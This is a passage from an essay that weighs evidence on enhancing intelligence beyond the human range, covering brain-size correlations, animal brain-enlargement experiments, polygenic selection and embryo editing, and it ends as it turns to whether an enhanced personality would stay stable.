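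If culture is the main cause, a single enlarged brain in a society of ordinary people might seem disappointing even if its capacity had no limit. It could learn everything its society knew, but it would still have to discover anything more by experiment. A large group of fast emulations could build up a culture of their own, so on this explanation greater speed and numbers are more promising than greater size.

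### Cannell's universal learning machine

Cannell emphasizes both brain size and culture. In his view, mammal brains share one general learning design, and evolution made the human version mainly by enlarging it and lengthening childhood. Language then let people learn from many lifetimes of experience instead of one. He expects the same design to learn almost anything if it is large enough and gets enough training, so he has little reason to expect a limit just above the human level.

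Neuron counts support only part of this. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* explains that neurons, mass and brain structures scale differently in different orders of mammals, so mammal brains aren't all larger or smaller copies of one model. Cannell could correctly reply that the number of neurons in a gram of tissue isn't part of the learning method, but then the counts can't confirm his view either. To test it directly, researchers would need to compare how the neurons of different species learn.

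Cannell also suspects that a human brain already has more connections than it can train with one lifetime of experience. If so, someone with a brain twice as large might need a much longer education to benefit from it. He bases this on artificial networks, and a reader objected that nobody knows how to convert neurons and years of experience into the quantities used for those networks, even to within a factor of ten. But the general point is plausible. An emulation could get the extra experience sooner than a biological person by running faster.

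### Brain size and IQ

Large reviews have found a weaker correlation between brain size and IQ in people than Bostrom and colleagues gave. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people. It estimated the correlation at 0.24, which means that brain size statistically accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ.

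If the relation between brain size and IQ held outside the normal range, doubling the size of an average person's brain would still leave their IQ well within the human range. With a correlation of 0.24, a brain one SD larger than average goes with an IQ about 3.6 points higher. One SD of brain size is roughly a tenth of the average, so a brain of twice the average size would be about ten SDs above it. A straight-line extrapolation then adds 36 points, for an IQ of 136. If each compounding 10% increase in size adds 3.6 points instead, the total gain is about 26.

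By contrast, the human brain is only about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. The difference in ability seems far greater than a few dozen IQ points, though no IQ scale includes chimpanzees. This may be partly because natural selection readjusted the rest of the brain as it grew, whereas an unusually large brain today has not been readjusted in this way. That would favour the weak version of the hypothesis, in which a larger brain needs a lot of redesign before the extra size helps much.

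The correlation has other possible explanations, though. Within a species, larger brains may not have more neurons, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2015 that in mice they don't. If the same is true of people, we can learn little from the correlation about what extra neurons would do. Harmful mutations could also make some brains both smaller and less capable. AI Impacts compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that differ in speed because some have broken parts. Repairing a car makes it faster, but doesn't show what a larger engine would do.

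Fossils also suggest that brain size is only loosely related to ability. *Evolution of human intelligence* puts the brain volume of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human from the Indonesian island of Flores, at about 380 cm³. That is about a third of the brain volume of its proposed ancestor, *Homo erectus*, but *H. floresiensis* apparently made equally sophisticated tools. However, stone tools are a crude measure of ability, and a species could keep making them by imitation even if its brain had become too small to invent them.

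### How far comparisons can reach

Cross-species studies contain fewer independent cases than species. Chimpanzees and gorillas both have large brains partly because they inherited them from the same ancestor, so counting them as two independent cases overstates the evidence linking brain size to ability. Researchers can correct for this with a family tree, but large brains and flexible behaviour evolved together in only a few separate groups, such as apes, elephants, toothed whales, parrots and crows. With so few cases, one disputed count in whales can change the conclusion.

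Humans also design all the tests, so a low score may mean only that the task suits another kind of animal. An animal that has never seen glass may reach for food behind a transparent wall because it doesn't know the wall is there. Elephants rely on smell more than primates do, and whales can't handle most of the equipment.

Comparisons between species can't confirm how ability changes with the number of neurons above the human range, because humans are at the top of the scale. The existing animals would fit equally well whether ability kept rising or leveled off immediately above us. Species also differ in their genes, childhoods and ways of life, so to isolate the effect of brain size, researchers have to enlarge the brains of one species and see what changes.

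## Experiments that enlarge or alter animal brains

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeders can enlarge a species' brains by selection, much as they enlarged chickens. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger brains to test the idea that brain size is a compromise between the benefits of greater ability and the energy a larger brain uses.

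Researchers bred one line of guppies for large brains relative to body length and another for small brains. Because they couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest relative brain sizes. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that they did this in three separate stocks, each starting with 75 pairs. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the lines. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

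The researchers then gave females a number task. They put a card with two symbols at one end of the tank and a card with four at the other, and always placed food next to the same number. In training, the symbols on the two-symbol card were larger, so that both cards had the same total symbol area. In the test, all the symbols were the same size and there was no food. The researchers recorded which card each fish swam to first. The large-brained females chose correctly more often, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

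Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the task had measured learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred the card with four symbols. Kotrschal's group replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) that every fish had eaten every day, because the training food was its only food. They had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference. The reply is good on feeding but weaker on preference, because a significant difference among trained fish and a nonsignificant one among untrained fish don't establish that training had an effect. To establish that, the researchers would have to compare the two differences directly.

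Later experiments on the same breeding lines gave mixed results. Males had been hard to motivate with food, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, put a female at the end of a maze, and the large-brained males learned the route faster. But when researchers gave 96 females from the seventh generation a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size didn't predict how they learned. This doesn't overturn the first result, which came from a different task involving number, but it suggests that the advantage is limited to some kinds of learning.

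Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and the large-brained fish didn't make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently. But *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived better when living with predators. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* that the large-brained lines also had a more "proactive" personality, which roughly means bolder and more exploratory. This is a small example of temperament changing when breeders select only for brain size.

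All these comparisons are between large-brained and small-brained lines, with no ordinary guppies, so part of the difference in learning may arise because breeding made the small-brained fish worse at it. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory that brains and guts compete for energy, said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals.

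### Mice with better memories

Most experiments on mammals have changed a single gene instead. The best known involved the NMDA receptor, a channel on the receiving side of a synapse. It opens fully only if the sending neuron releases its signal while the receiving neuron is already active, so it can detect when these two events happen together. This helps strengthen the connection between the neurons. One of the receptor's possible components, NR2B, keeps the channel open longer, and young animals have proportionally more of it than adults.

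In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues reported that mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain learned and remembered better than ordinary mice. Wang, Cui and colleagues found a similar improvement in rats (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009), so the effect wasn't limited to one strain of mouse.

In 2001, Feng Wei and colleagues found a drawback to the extra NR2B. The mice reacted normally to brief pain but were more sensitive to pain that lasted. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes two of the tests. After an injection of formalin, an irritant, the mice with extra NR2B responded more strongly in the last phase of the reaction. They were also more sensitive to touch one and three days after an injection that caused inflammation.

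Lasting pain seems to depend partly on the same strengthening of synapses as memory does. In other experiments, inflammation increased NR2B in a pain-related part of the forebrain, and drugs that blocked NR2B reduced the sensitivity to touch. The mice had extra NR2B in pain-related areas as well as in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, so a change confined to the hippocampus might improve memory without increasing pain. But if a mutation could also have confined the change to the hippocampus, increased pain doesn't explain why mice haven't evolved it.

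Other mutations that improve memory have made it harder for mice to change what they have learned. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes mice with extra AC1, an enzyme involved in strengthening synapses, which were better at recognising objects but slower to lose their fear of a place where they no longer received shocks. Inhibiting another enzyme, calcineurin, also strengthened memories of fear and of unpleasant tastes but made them more persistent. Losing a fear is itself a form of learning, so these changes did not improve learning of every kind.

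### Human cells in mouse brains

Other researchers have added human tissue to animal brains. Astrocytes are cells that support neurons and influence their synapses, and human astrocytes are larger and more complex than those of mice. In 2013, Xiaoning Han and colleagues injected human glial progenitor cells, which can develop into astrocytes, into the forebrains of newborn mice. They chose mice with deficient immune systems so that the mice would not reject the cells.

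*Human astrocytes* reports that the human cells spread through the mouse's cortex and hippocampus and kept the size and complexity typical of human astrocytes. They also connected to the mouse's own astrocytes and blood vessels, and each touched more synapses than a mouse astrocyte does. According to *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*, the mice had stronger signals between neurons and learned better. Mice that received mouse cells instead didn't improve, so the injection itself can't explain the result.

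This is good evidence that a brain can use tissue it didn't evolve with. But the neurons were the mouse's own, so the experiment doesn't show whether a brain can use extra neurons. The mice were also newborn, so their brains could develop around the new cells, and an adult brain might have more trouble using them.

A later experiment makes the improvement harder to interpret. Researchers transplanted into mice human glial cells with a mutation that causes an inherited form of Alzheimer's disease. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* reports that the mutation improved spatial learning, especially in males, although the mutant cells multiplied less. If a mutation that harms people can help mice, better learning in such mice isn't enough to show that the human cells act as they do in people. The researchers also urged caution in interpreting such transplants.

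### A human gene for a larger cortex

ARHGAP11B is a gene found only in humans. During development, it makes certain progenitor cells divide more often, so the cortex ends up with more neurons, especially in its upper layers. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* summarises experiments that added the gene to other species. The mouse cortex is normally smooth, but it folded in about half of the embryos that briefly had the gene. In ferrets, new neurons formed over a longer period. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* that the ferrets' neurons were still more densely packed after birth.

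In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) gave embryos of marmosets, which are small monkeys, the ARHGAP11B gene and the human DNA that controls it. The fetuses had a larger cortex with more upper-layer neurons, and it had begun to fold at an age when a marmoset's cortex is normally still smooth. The researchers didn't let any of these marmosets be born. Wieland Huttner, who led the work, explained in Technology Networks' *Human specific gene causes a larger neocortex in monkeys* that the effects on the brain after birth were unforeseeable, so he thought it ethically necessary to study fetuses first. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the larger cortex would make a marmoset more intelligent.

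Huttner's group did let mice with the gene grow up. In *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice*, Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues (2021) found that the adults still had a larger cortex and more upper-layer neurons. The mice also had more flexible memories and were less anxious. In *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, a statement from his institute, MPI-CBG, Huttner said that the flexibility most likely indicated better cognitive abilities. The paper more cautiously described the results as "consistent with" the larger cortex causing some of the changes in behaviour.

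Lower anxiety may improve results in some tests, because a calmer mouse may explore more without being any better at learning. It is also unclear whether the change helps or harms the mouse, since one that is less anxious in a cage might not live long among predators in the wild.

### Macaques with human genes

Two experiments have tested the abilities of monkeys with added human genes. The first used MCPH1. People with severe mutations in this gene have very small brains, as do mice and monkeys whose version researchers have disabled. *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes 11 macaques that each received between two and nine copies of the human version. Five survived infancy. Of the other six, two died in a late miscarriage, one died of unknown causes at 76 days old, and the researchers killed three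 as fetuses to study their brains.

The survivors' brains matured more slowly than those of six ordinary macaques but didn't end up larger. Their cortical grey matter reached its peak volume an average of 164 days later. Human brains also develop slowly, and the researchers suggested that slow development gave the monkeys longer to learn from experience. Thompson-Schill and colleagues made a similar argument about children.

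In the memory task, a monkey saw a coloured shape on a screen and had to pick it out again after a delay. The monkeys with the human gene did better at every delay up to 32 seconds and responded faster. But at most five of them could have taken part, and they differed from the ordinary monkeys in other ways. The researchers had delivered them by caesarean about a week early, and three of the five were twins. People raised all five, while three of the six ordinary monkeys grew up with their mothers. Ordinary monkeys had similar brain volumes whether people or their mothers raised them, but upbringing could still have affected memory or ease with a touch screen. Giving each monkey hundreds of trials would measure its memory more precisely, but would not show whether the better results came from the gene or from something else about these few animals.

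The MCPH1 result also shows a problem with inferring how to improve a brain from what damages it. Losing the gene makes the brain much smaller, but extra copies didn't make it larger.

Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, compared four macaques that carried the gene SRGAP2C with four that did not. This time, people raised both groups. SRGAP2C appeared in our ancestors about 2.4 million years ago, and it slows the maturing of connections between neurons by blocking the older gene from which it was copied. The brains of the monkeys with SRGAP2C were smaller at three months but kept growing for longer. Their occipital lobes, which handle vision, stayed smaller throughout the three years of scans.

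One test required the monkeys to pick food out of holes of different sizes. At three to four years old, the monkeys with the gene were slower than the others, but at seven to eight they were faster and succeeded more often. If the researchers had tested the monkeys only at the younger age, they would have concluded that the gene made them clumsier. An enhanced child might likewise seem slow for years before any benefit appeared. In another test, the monkeys with the gene were less likely to reach straight for food behind a transparent board, a mistake like the one MacLean's cylinder task measures.

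With four monkeys in each group, the difference between the groups could plausibly be due to chance. Even if the gene did nothing, all four monkeys that carried it would outscore all four of the others on about one task in 70. The researchers used several tasks and measures, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance.

### What the gains cost

The table compares the experiments that tested animals after birth.

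| Change | Effect on the brain | Gain | Cost or possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppies bred for brain size | 9% to 15% difference between lines | Better number learning in females, faster maze learning in males | Smaller guts, fewer offspring, slower early growth in females |
| Extra NR2B in mice | Channels stay open for longer | Better learning and memory | Greater sensitivity to lasting pain |
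| Human glial cells in mice | Human astrocytes in cortex and hippocampus | Better learning | Unclear, because the mice also had deficient immune systems |
| ARHGAP11B in mice | Larger cortex, more upper-layer neurons | More flexible memory | Less anxiety, which could be dangerous in the wild |
| MCPH1 in macaques | Slower maturation, no lasting enlargement | Better short-term memory, faster reactions | Longer immaturity |
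| SRGAP2C in macaques | Longer growth, smaller occipital lobe | Better hand skills as adults | Slower at a hand task when young |

Algernon's law predicts a loss of fitness, and the guppies are the best test of this because the researchers counted their offspring. The guppies bred for larger brains had fewer, which fits the law well. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* traces the difference in brain size to the activity of one gene, and the quick response to breeding suggests that wild guppies already had the variants needed for larger brains. The drop in offspring is a plausible reason those variants hadn't spread.

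The guppy results also give some reason to doubt that people could support larger brains by eating more, since the fish were fed regularly and their guts still shrank. Perhaps the genes that enlarged the brain also changed how the body divided its resources during growth, in which case extra food later wouldn't fully reverse the effect. People may be different, but plentiful food may not remove the tradeoff entirely.

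The shorter list of drawbacks for the other animals is weak evidence against the law. Caged animals don't have to find food or escape predators, so a change that would kill them in the wild may look harmless. Researchers also tend to find drawbacks only when they test for them. If Wei and colleagues hadn't tested the NR2B mice for pain, those mice would have looked like an exception to the law.

The human genes are a different kind of test, because they have already undergone natural selection in humans. Monkeys may lack them because the right mutation never occurred in their ancestors, or because a longer childhood would be too great a disadvantage for a monkey. These experiments are therefore more informative about whether a brain still works after one part changes. The results so far are encouraging, since the surviving macaques showed no increase in self-injury or other abnormal behaviour.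 But the researchers could choose genes that had helped to build a working human brain, whereas anyone who wants to take people beyond the human range has no more capable species to copy from.

### How much change a brain can absorb

The experiments partly support the reply that brains adapt to added tissue. Mouse brains used human astrocytes, and mice with extra cortical neurons grew up able to learn. Selection enlarged the guppies' brains without changing the relative sizes of their regions, which is close to Hanson's proposal to scale up every part together. But in every case the change was present from the start of development or soon after birth. These results are therefore more relevant to embryo editing than to adding tissue to an adult, whose brain has already formed most of its connections.

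The changes were also small. A brain growing by 15% at a time would need about five steps to double in size, and Yudkowsky worried that each step would leave it less able to tolerate the next. The guppy results are only weak evidence of what repeated enlargement would do. The difference between the lines reached 9% in the first two generations, and *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6% after two more, so the second pair of generations added only about half as much as the first. This apparent slowdown could be a sign of an approaching limit, but it could easily be measurement error, since estimates for the fifth generation range from 12.5% to 15.4%.

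Even a clear limit in guppies would be weak evidence of where any human limit lies, because all these animals started far below human ability and gained only abilities that other species already have. Continuing the guppy experiment for dozens of generations could still show whether each increase in brain size adds less ability than the last. Breeders would need to keep an unselected line for comparison and give every generation the same tests, including some too hard for any living guppy.

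## Human genetic variation and how far it can be extrapolated

Nobody has bred people for intelligence the way researchers bred guppies for brain size, but geneticists can compare the DNA and test scores of many people and calculate what a more favourable combination of the same genes might do. These calculations lead to some of the most extreme predictions about human enhancement, including IQs above 1,000.

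### From coin flips to a bell curve

People's DNA differs at millions of places. At those that affect intelligence, one version usually raises test scores very slightly compared with the other. Suppose there are 10,000 such places, every favourable version adds the same small amount, and a person is as likely to have it as not. A person's total then behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 coin flips. Nearly everyone gets close to 5,000, because a much higher total would take too many lucky flips, and a graph of the totals forms a bell curve. Its standard deviation is

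√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50.

Someone with 5,050 favourable versions is therefore one SD above average. Someone with all 10,000 has 5,000 more than average, which is 100 SDs. The calculation assumes that effects are additive, meaning each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants a person carries.

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, also arrives at 100 SDs, but he equates one SD with about 100 extra variants instead of 50. The difference comes from the counting method. If each favourable version counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, the SD is √10,000, or 100. Replacing an unfavourable version with a favourable one then adds two to the total, so 50 replacements still raise it by one SD. The average is zero and the maximum is 10,000, so the best genome is again 100 SDs above average.

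Hsu tried to measure the number of variants per SD by comparing the DNA of several thousand people in pairs. He got about 40, but the random noise in his method was equivalent to 50 to 100 variants, so he could have got this result by chance. He took it mainly as a sign that the total number of variants isn't much more than 10,000, since a much larger total would have produced a clear signal.

The assumption that both versions are equally common matters more. Hsu thinks the unfavourable versions are mostly the rarer ones. In his example each has a frequency of 10%, so the average person carries 1,000 of them and one SD is about 30. Removing all 1,000 would raise that person by about 33 SDs, which is a third of the headline figure but still far beyond any human if the effects kept adding up.

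### Room to select

The same sum gives absurd results for height. Hsu estimated about as many variants for height as for intelligence, and one SD of height is about 7 cm. A person with every height-increasing variant would be nearly nine metres tall, and a person with none would be about minus five metres tall. Additivity clearly fails before either extreme. The sum shows that someone selecting for intelligence wouldn't run out of variants, but it can't show that ability would keep rising, because it already assumes that.

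Smaller increases need much less genetic change. In the coin-flip model, a person seven SDs above average has 5,350 favourable versions instead of 5,000. That person would probably be more able than anyone who has ever lived, but would still have the unfavourable version at 4,650 places. The model treats all differences in ability as genetic. If genes account for only half of the variation, a rise of seven SDs in IQ takes about ten SDs of genetic change, or 500 extra favourable versions, which is still only a twentieth of the 10,000 places in the model.

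Breeders have produced changes this large in other species. Hsu cites a maize experiment that has run for more than 100 generations, where the lines selected for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 of the original SDs. The plants show no sign of running out of useful variation. As with the chickens, though, the breeders could grow each generation and discard the failures. Some of the difference also comes from the line selected for low oil.

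### Selecting on an imperfect score

Nobody knows what all the relevant variants do, so any real attempt would have to rely on a polygenic score. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who promotes research on raising human intelligence, estimates the effect in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He uses a score that explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, which he rounds down to a ninth. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that, or one third, so each SD of score predicts a third of an SD of IQ. A child whose score was 10 SDs above average would have an expected IQ about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points, above average.

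Choosing among embryos can't provide 10 SDs of selection. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by even one SD. Benson-Tilsen relies on techniques that have not yet worked in humans, such as repeatedly producing cells like eggs and sperm in a dish and keeping those with the best scores.

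He wants many people to be seven SDs above average, because he thinks the problems of creating advanced AI safely are too hard for people alive today. He advises against going further, since changing how humans develop carries many risks and he sees no need to take more of them. With a score as accurate as the one in his example, reaching seven SDs would take 21 SDs of selection.

Part of a score's accuracy may come from family background. Parents who carry variants linked to longer schooling may also have more books and money, and their children receive both the variants and the home environment. A score based on comparisons between families would wrongly attribute some of the home's effect to genes. Hsu thinks the home matters little, because the IQs of unrelated children adopted into the same family are almost uncorrelated (0.05, against 0.47 for siblings raised together). But families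 that adopt are rarely very poor, so adoption studies may miss some of the home's effect.

Comparing siblings largely avoids the problem, because each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants. Aysu Okbay and colleagues, in a 2022 study of the education of three million people, estimated that a genetic score for cognitive performance kept about 82% of its effect after they allowed for family background. If the same is true of Benson-Tilsen's score, 10 SDs of selection would add about 41 points instead of 50. Short, unreliable tests bias the estimate downward. If people's test results correlate only 0.6 with their results on a retake, the genetic score correlates about 1.3 times as strongly with their real ability as with their test results, and the two corrections roughly cancel.

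| Share of IQ variation the score explains | Gain from 10 SDs of selection | Selection needed for a 7 SD gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (one ninth, less family effects) | 41 points | 26 SDs |
| One ninth | 50 points | 21 SDs |
| 25% | 75 points | 14 SDs |
| 50% | 106 points | 10 SDs |

Companies that sell embryo tests have a stake in these figures. Two founders of an embryo-editing company wrote in 2025 that testing by another company, Herasight, could raise a child's IQ by four to nine points. They expected the best of ten embryos to be about six points above the parents' average. The SD of scores among a couple's embryos is about 0.7 times that of the whole population, and the best of ten is typically 1.5 of these smaller SDs above the embryos' average. A six-point gain would therefore require each population SD of score to add about 0.37 SDs of IQ among siblings. That is slightly higher than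 Benson-Tilsen's one third and not implausible, but the claim comes from within the industry. A test on siblings by researchers with no commercial interest would be much better evidence.

### Whether effects keep adding up

Geneticists have good reasons to use additive models. In Hsu's data, the correlation between relatives' IQs is roughly proportional to the share of genes they have in common. It is 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.38, almost exactly half, for ordinary siblings raised apart. Cattle breeders also predict milk yield successfully by adding up small genetic effects. Additivity has an evolutionary explanation too. Reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so selection can easily spread a variant that helps on its own, but a combination that works only as a set usually breaks up before it can spread.

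These reasons apply to people within the normal range and establish little outside it. A forum critic of embryo editing illustrated this with two models. In one, each variant adds one IQ point, and in the other, each multiplies IQ by 1.01. For a person who starts at 100 and gets five variants, the models predict 105 and 105.1, and no study could tell them apart. With 500 variants, they predict 600 and about 14,500. The true curve could just as easily bend downwards.

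Hsu's own explanation of additivity adds to the doubt. Two variants may interact strongly, but if both are rare, hardly anyone has both, and a population study will barely detect the interaction. Editing many rare variants into one embryo would produce the combinations that the study missed. However, if Hsu is right that the rare variants are mostly harmful, an editor would mostly be replacing them with common ones, and the child would have fewer rare combinations than anyone alive. Additivity is therefore a safer assumption for removing rare harmful variants than for adding rare helpful ones.

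Delilah Zabaneh and colleagues (2018) compared the DNA of 1,238 people from about the top three in 10,000 for intelligence with that of ordinary people. The genetic influences on being in this group correlated 0.86 with those on IQ in the general population, so largely the same variants seem to matter at 3.4 SDs above average and near the middle. The study couldn't show what happens at seven SDs, because there is nobody at that level to sample.

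### Settings that have an optimum

A more specific objection is that many variants may adjust something in the brain that can be too high or too low. Suppose 100 variants each raise the level of a chemical that most people have too little of. The average person carries seven of them. The best number is 15, and nobody carries more than that. All 100 would therefore look helpful in a population study, but a child who received all of them would have far too much of the chemical and might be severely ill.

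How serious this is depends on how many separate settings there are. In the coin-flip model, a rise of seven SDs takes 350 extra favourable variants. If the 10,000 variants are divided equally among 100 independent settings, each setting gets only 3.5 of the extra ones. One SD for a setting is five variants, so each rises by just 0.7 SDs, a level many ordinary people exceed. The child would be extraordinary only in having so many favourable settings at once. With ten settings, each would have to rise by 2.2 SDs, which is unusual but still human. If all the variants affected a single setting, it would have to rise by the full seven SDs. Even with 100 settings, a child with all 10,000 favourable versions would be 10 SDs above average on each setting, far beyond anything in a living person.

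So the objection is very strong against an IQ of 1,000 and much weaker against Benson-Tilsen's goal, provided that the settings are numerous and don't interfere with one another. Nobody knows how many settings there are. Small changes near an optimum make almost no difference, so a variant with a measurable effect suggests that the average person isn't at the optimum for whatever the variant adjusts. But we can't tell from its effect near the average how far away the optimum is.

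### Variants that affect several traits

Many variants influence more than one trait, so raising intelligence could change others. Geneticists measure this with a genetic correlation, which is positive if variants that raise one trait tend to raise the other. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) found a genetic correlation of roughly 0.2 between intelligence and autism. The correlation with schizophrenia was about −0.2, and those with ADHD, symptoms of depression and Alzheimer's disease were also negative. Variants linked to higher intelligence therefore tend to go with a lower risk of these four conditions.

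Correlations this small hardly matter within the normal range, but they could matter a great deal in an extreme case. Geneticists often model a condition as occurring when a person's underlying risk, which follows a bell curve, passes a threshold. Suppose autism and intelligence are equally heritable, effects stay additive, and an editor chooses variants only for their effect on intelligence. Raising intelligence by seven SDs would then raise the underlying risk of autism by 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 SDs. If 2% of people are autistic now, about 26% of these children would be. By the same reasoning, the rate of schizophrenia would fall from 1% to about one in 10,000.

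An editor could avoid the extra autism risk. A correlation of 0.2 leaves many variants that raise intelligence without raising that risk, and the editor could also make changes that lower it. But this works only for effects that researchers have measured. Visscher and colleagues warn that it is very hard to predict how a new combination of variants would affect development before birth, and that an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive.

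### Harmful mutations or ordinary variation

Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed, called mutational load. If most differences in intelligence come from this load, raising intelligence would largely mean repairing these mutations. That would make it safer, and would explain why people don't already have the best versions of their genes, since new mutations keep arriving. But it would also suggest a limit, because repairing mutations wouldn't improve the brain's underlying design, just as repairing every broken part of the rocket cars in AI Impacts' example wouldn't give them larger engines.

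Hsu found some support for this view. Pairs of people who were both below average in ability or height differed at more places in the genome than pairs who were both above average, as we would expect if the rarer versions were mostly harmful. But the editing company's founders plotted each variant's effect against its frequency, using a much larger study of education, and found that even among variants with a frequency below 1%, about as many raised educational attainment as lowered it.

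The founders' evidence for common variants is stronger because their data were far better, although years of education are only a stand-in for intelligence. It is less informative about very rare mutations, which studies of this kind mostly miss. Common variants account for perhaps a fifth to a third of the variation in test scores, while twin studies attribute more than half of it to genes. Rare mutations could explain much of the gap, so common variants and rare mutations probably both matter.

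If common variants matter a lot, Algernon's law raises the question of why selection hasn't already made the favourable ones universal. One answer is that selection was still spreading them until recently. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues examined ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East and reported that variants linked today to higher intelligence test scores had become more common over roughly the last 9,000 years. An advocate of embryo editing took this to mean that average IQ in Europe had risen from about 70 to 100.

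That conclusion doesn't follow even if the genetic result is right. Two SDs of IQ are 30 points, but the advocate's chart showed SDs of polygenic score. If a score explains a ninth of the variation in IQ, a two-SD rise in the score predicts a rise of only 10 points. The genetic result is also uncertain, because scores built from living people are less accurate in populations with different ancestry, and some of the variants may be linked to schooling, which ancient farmers didn't have. In the same discussion, another reader put the rise in the score at about one SD, nearly all of it more than 2,000 years ago. If selection was favouring these variants so recently, it probably hadn't made them all universal, but that doesn't show how much they could raise ability in combination.

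### Editing embryos

Visscher and colleagues made the most careful published estimate of what genome editing could do, although they modelled diseases and their risk factors, not intelligence. They assumed that the variants linked to a disease cause it, that their effects are additive, and that editing starts from an average genome. In their model, ten edits cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6% and that of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, but that of depression only from 15% to 9%. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

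Intelligence would respond much more slowly. In their model, giving an embryo two copies of the version that raises a trait adds, on average,

2(1 − *p*)β,

where *p* is how common that version is and β is the effect of one copy. The gain is large when a version is both powerful and rare, since almost nobody has it already. Cholesterol has a few variants like this. For most traits, the effect of one copy is less than about 1% of an SD. With an effect of exactly 1% and a version that half of all chromosomes carry, one edit adds 0.01 SDs, or 0.15 IQ points. Ten edits would add 1.5 points, and a gain of seven SDs would take 700.

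Editing also requires more knowledge than selection about which variants cause a difference in the trait. A variant in a polygenic score is often only a marker that people tend to inherit along with a nearby causal variant. Choosing an embryo with the marker usually brings the causal variant too, but editing only the marker does nothing. If half the edited variants are only markers, half the predicted gain disappears. The figures are also unsettled. The company's founders first calculated that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points, then got about 85 after correcting some errors.

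Visscher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say editing at this scale isn't yet possible, but think edits to tens or hundreds of variants could become feasible in about 30 years. They also modelled accidental edits elsewhere in the genome and found that these could substantially reduce a child's health or fertility if frequent and harmful enough. As a cautious option, they discuss using only combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people.

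*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a commentary *Nature* published on the same day as the print version, argued that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits. This criticism applies even more strongly to editing for intelligence, which would need many more edits, each with a smaller and less certain effect. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* objected that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit creating genetically modified children.

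### Up to seven SDs, and beyond

A gain of 50 points for an average child, as in Benson-Tilsen's example, stays within the human range. It is reasonable to assume that the effects of genetic variants add up there, because people with such scores exist and their genetics looks much like everyone else's. Seven SDs is just beyond the human range. The variants for it probably exist, and the change to each brain setting could be small, but nobody has tested whether their effects would still add up. One supporter of genetic selection expected effects to keep adding up fairly well within the human range. If children with a predicted average IQ of 170 averaged 155, he would be surprised but not shocked. An average of 125 would shock him. A result that low would be good evidence for the capacity claim, and ordinary IQ tests could detect it.

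The genetic evidence doesn't extend to drastically transhuman intelligence. Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations comes from counting unused variants, and additivity has already failed for height at that distance. Human and chimpanzee DNA differs at about one place in 100, compared with one in 1,000 between two people, and at many of the places where we differ from chimpanzees, all living humans have the same DNA. A score built from differences among people has no information about those places, so it can't show which changes would take a brain as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's.

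## Whether a human personality would hold together

Neuron counts and gene scores can't explain how extra ability could damage a personality. The stability claim therefore needs a separate explanation, and writers have suggested several.

### Goals that shift in small steps

Human abilities and emotions may be tuned to each other. A person's goals depend partly on how strongly fear, affection, boredom and pride affect their decisions, and the strength of each emotion suits the brain it evolved in. In 2009, Yudkowsky warned that enhancing a person's brain could upset this balance and change their goals too gradually for them to notice.

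One of his readers described a mild version of this. An antidepressant had greatly improved the reader's energy and mood but also led to pointless arguments. The reader thought that a less introspective person would have missed the change.

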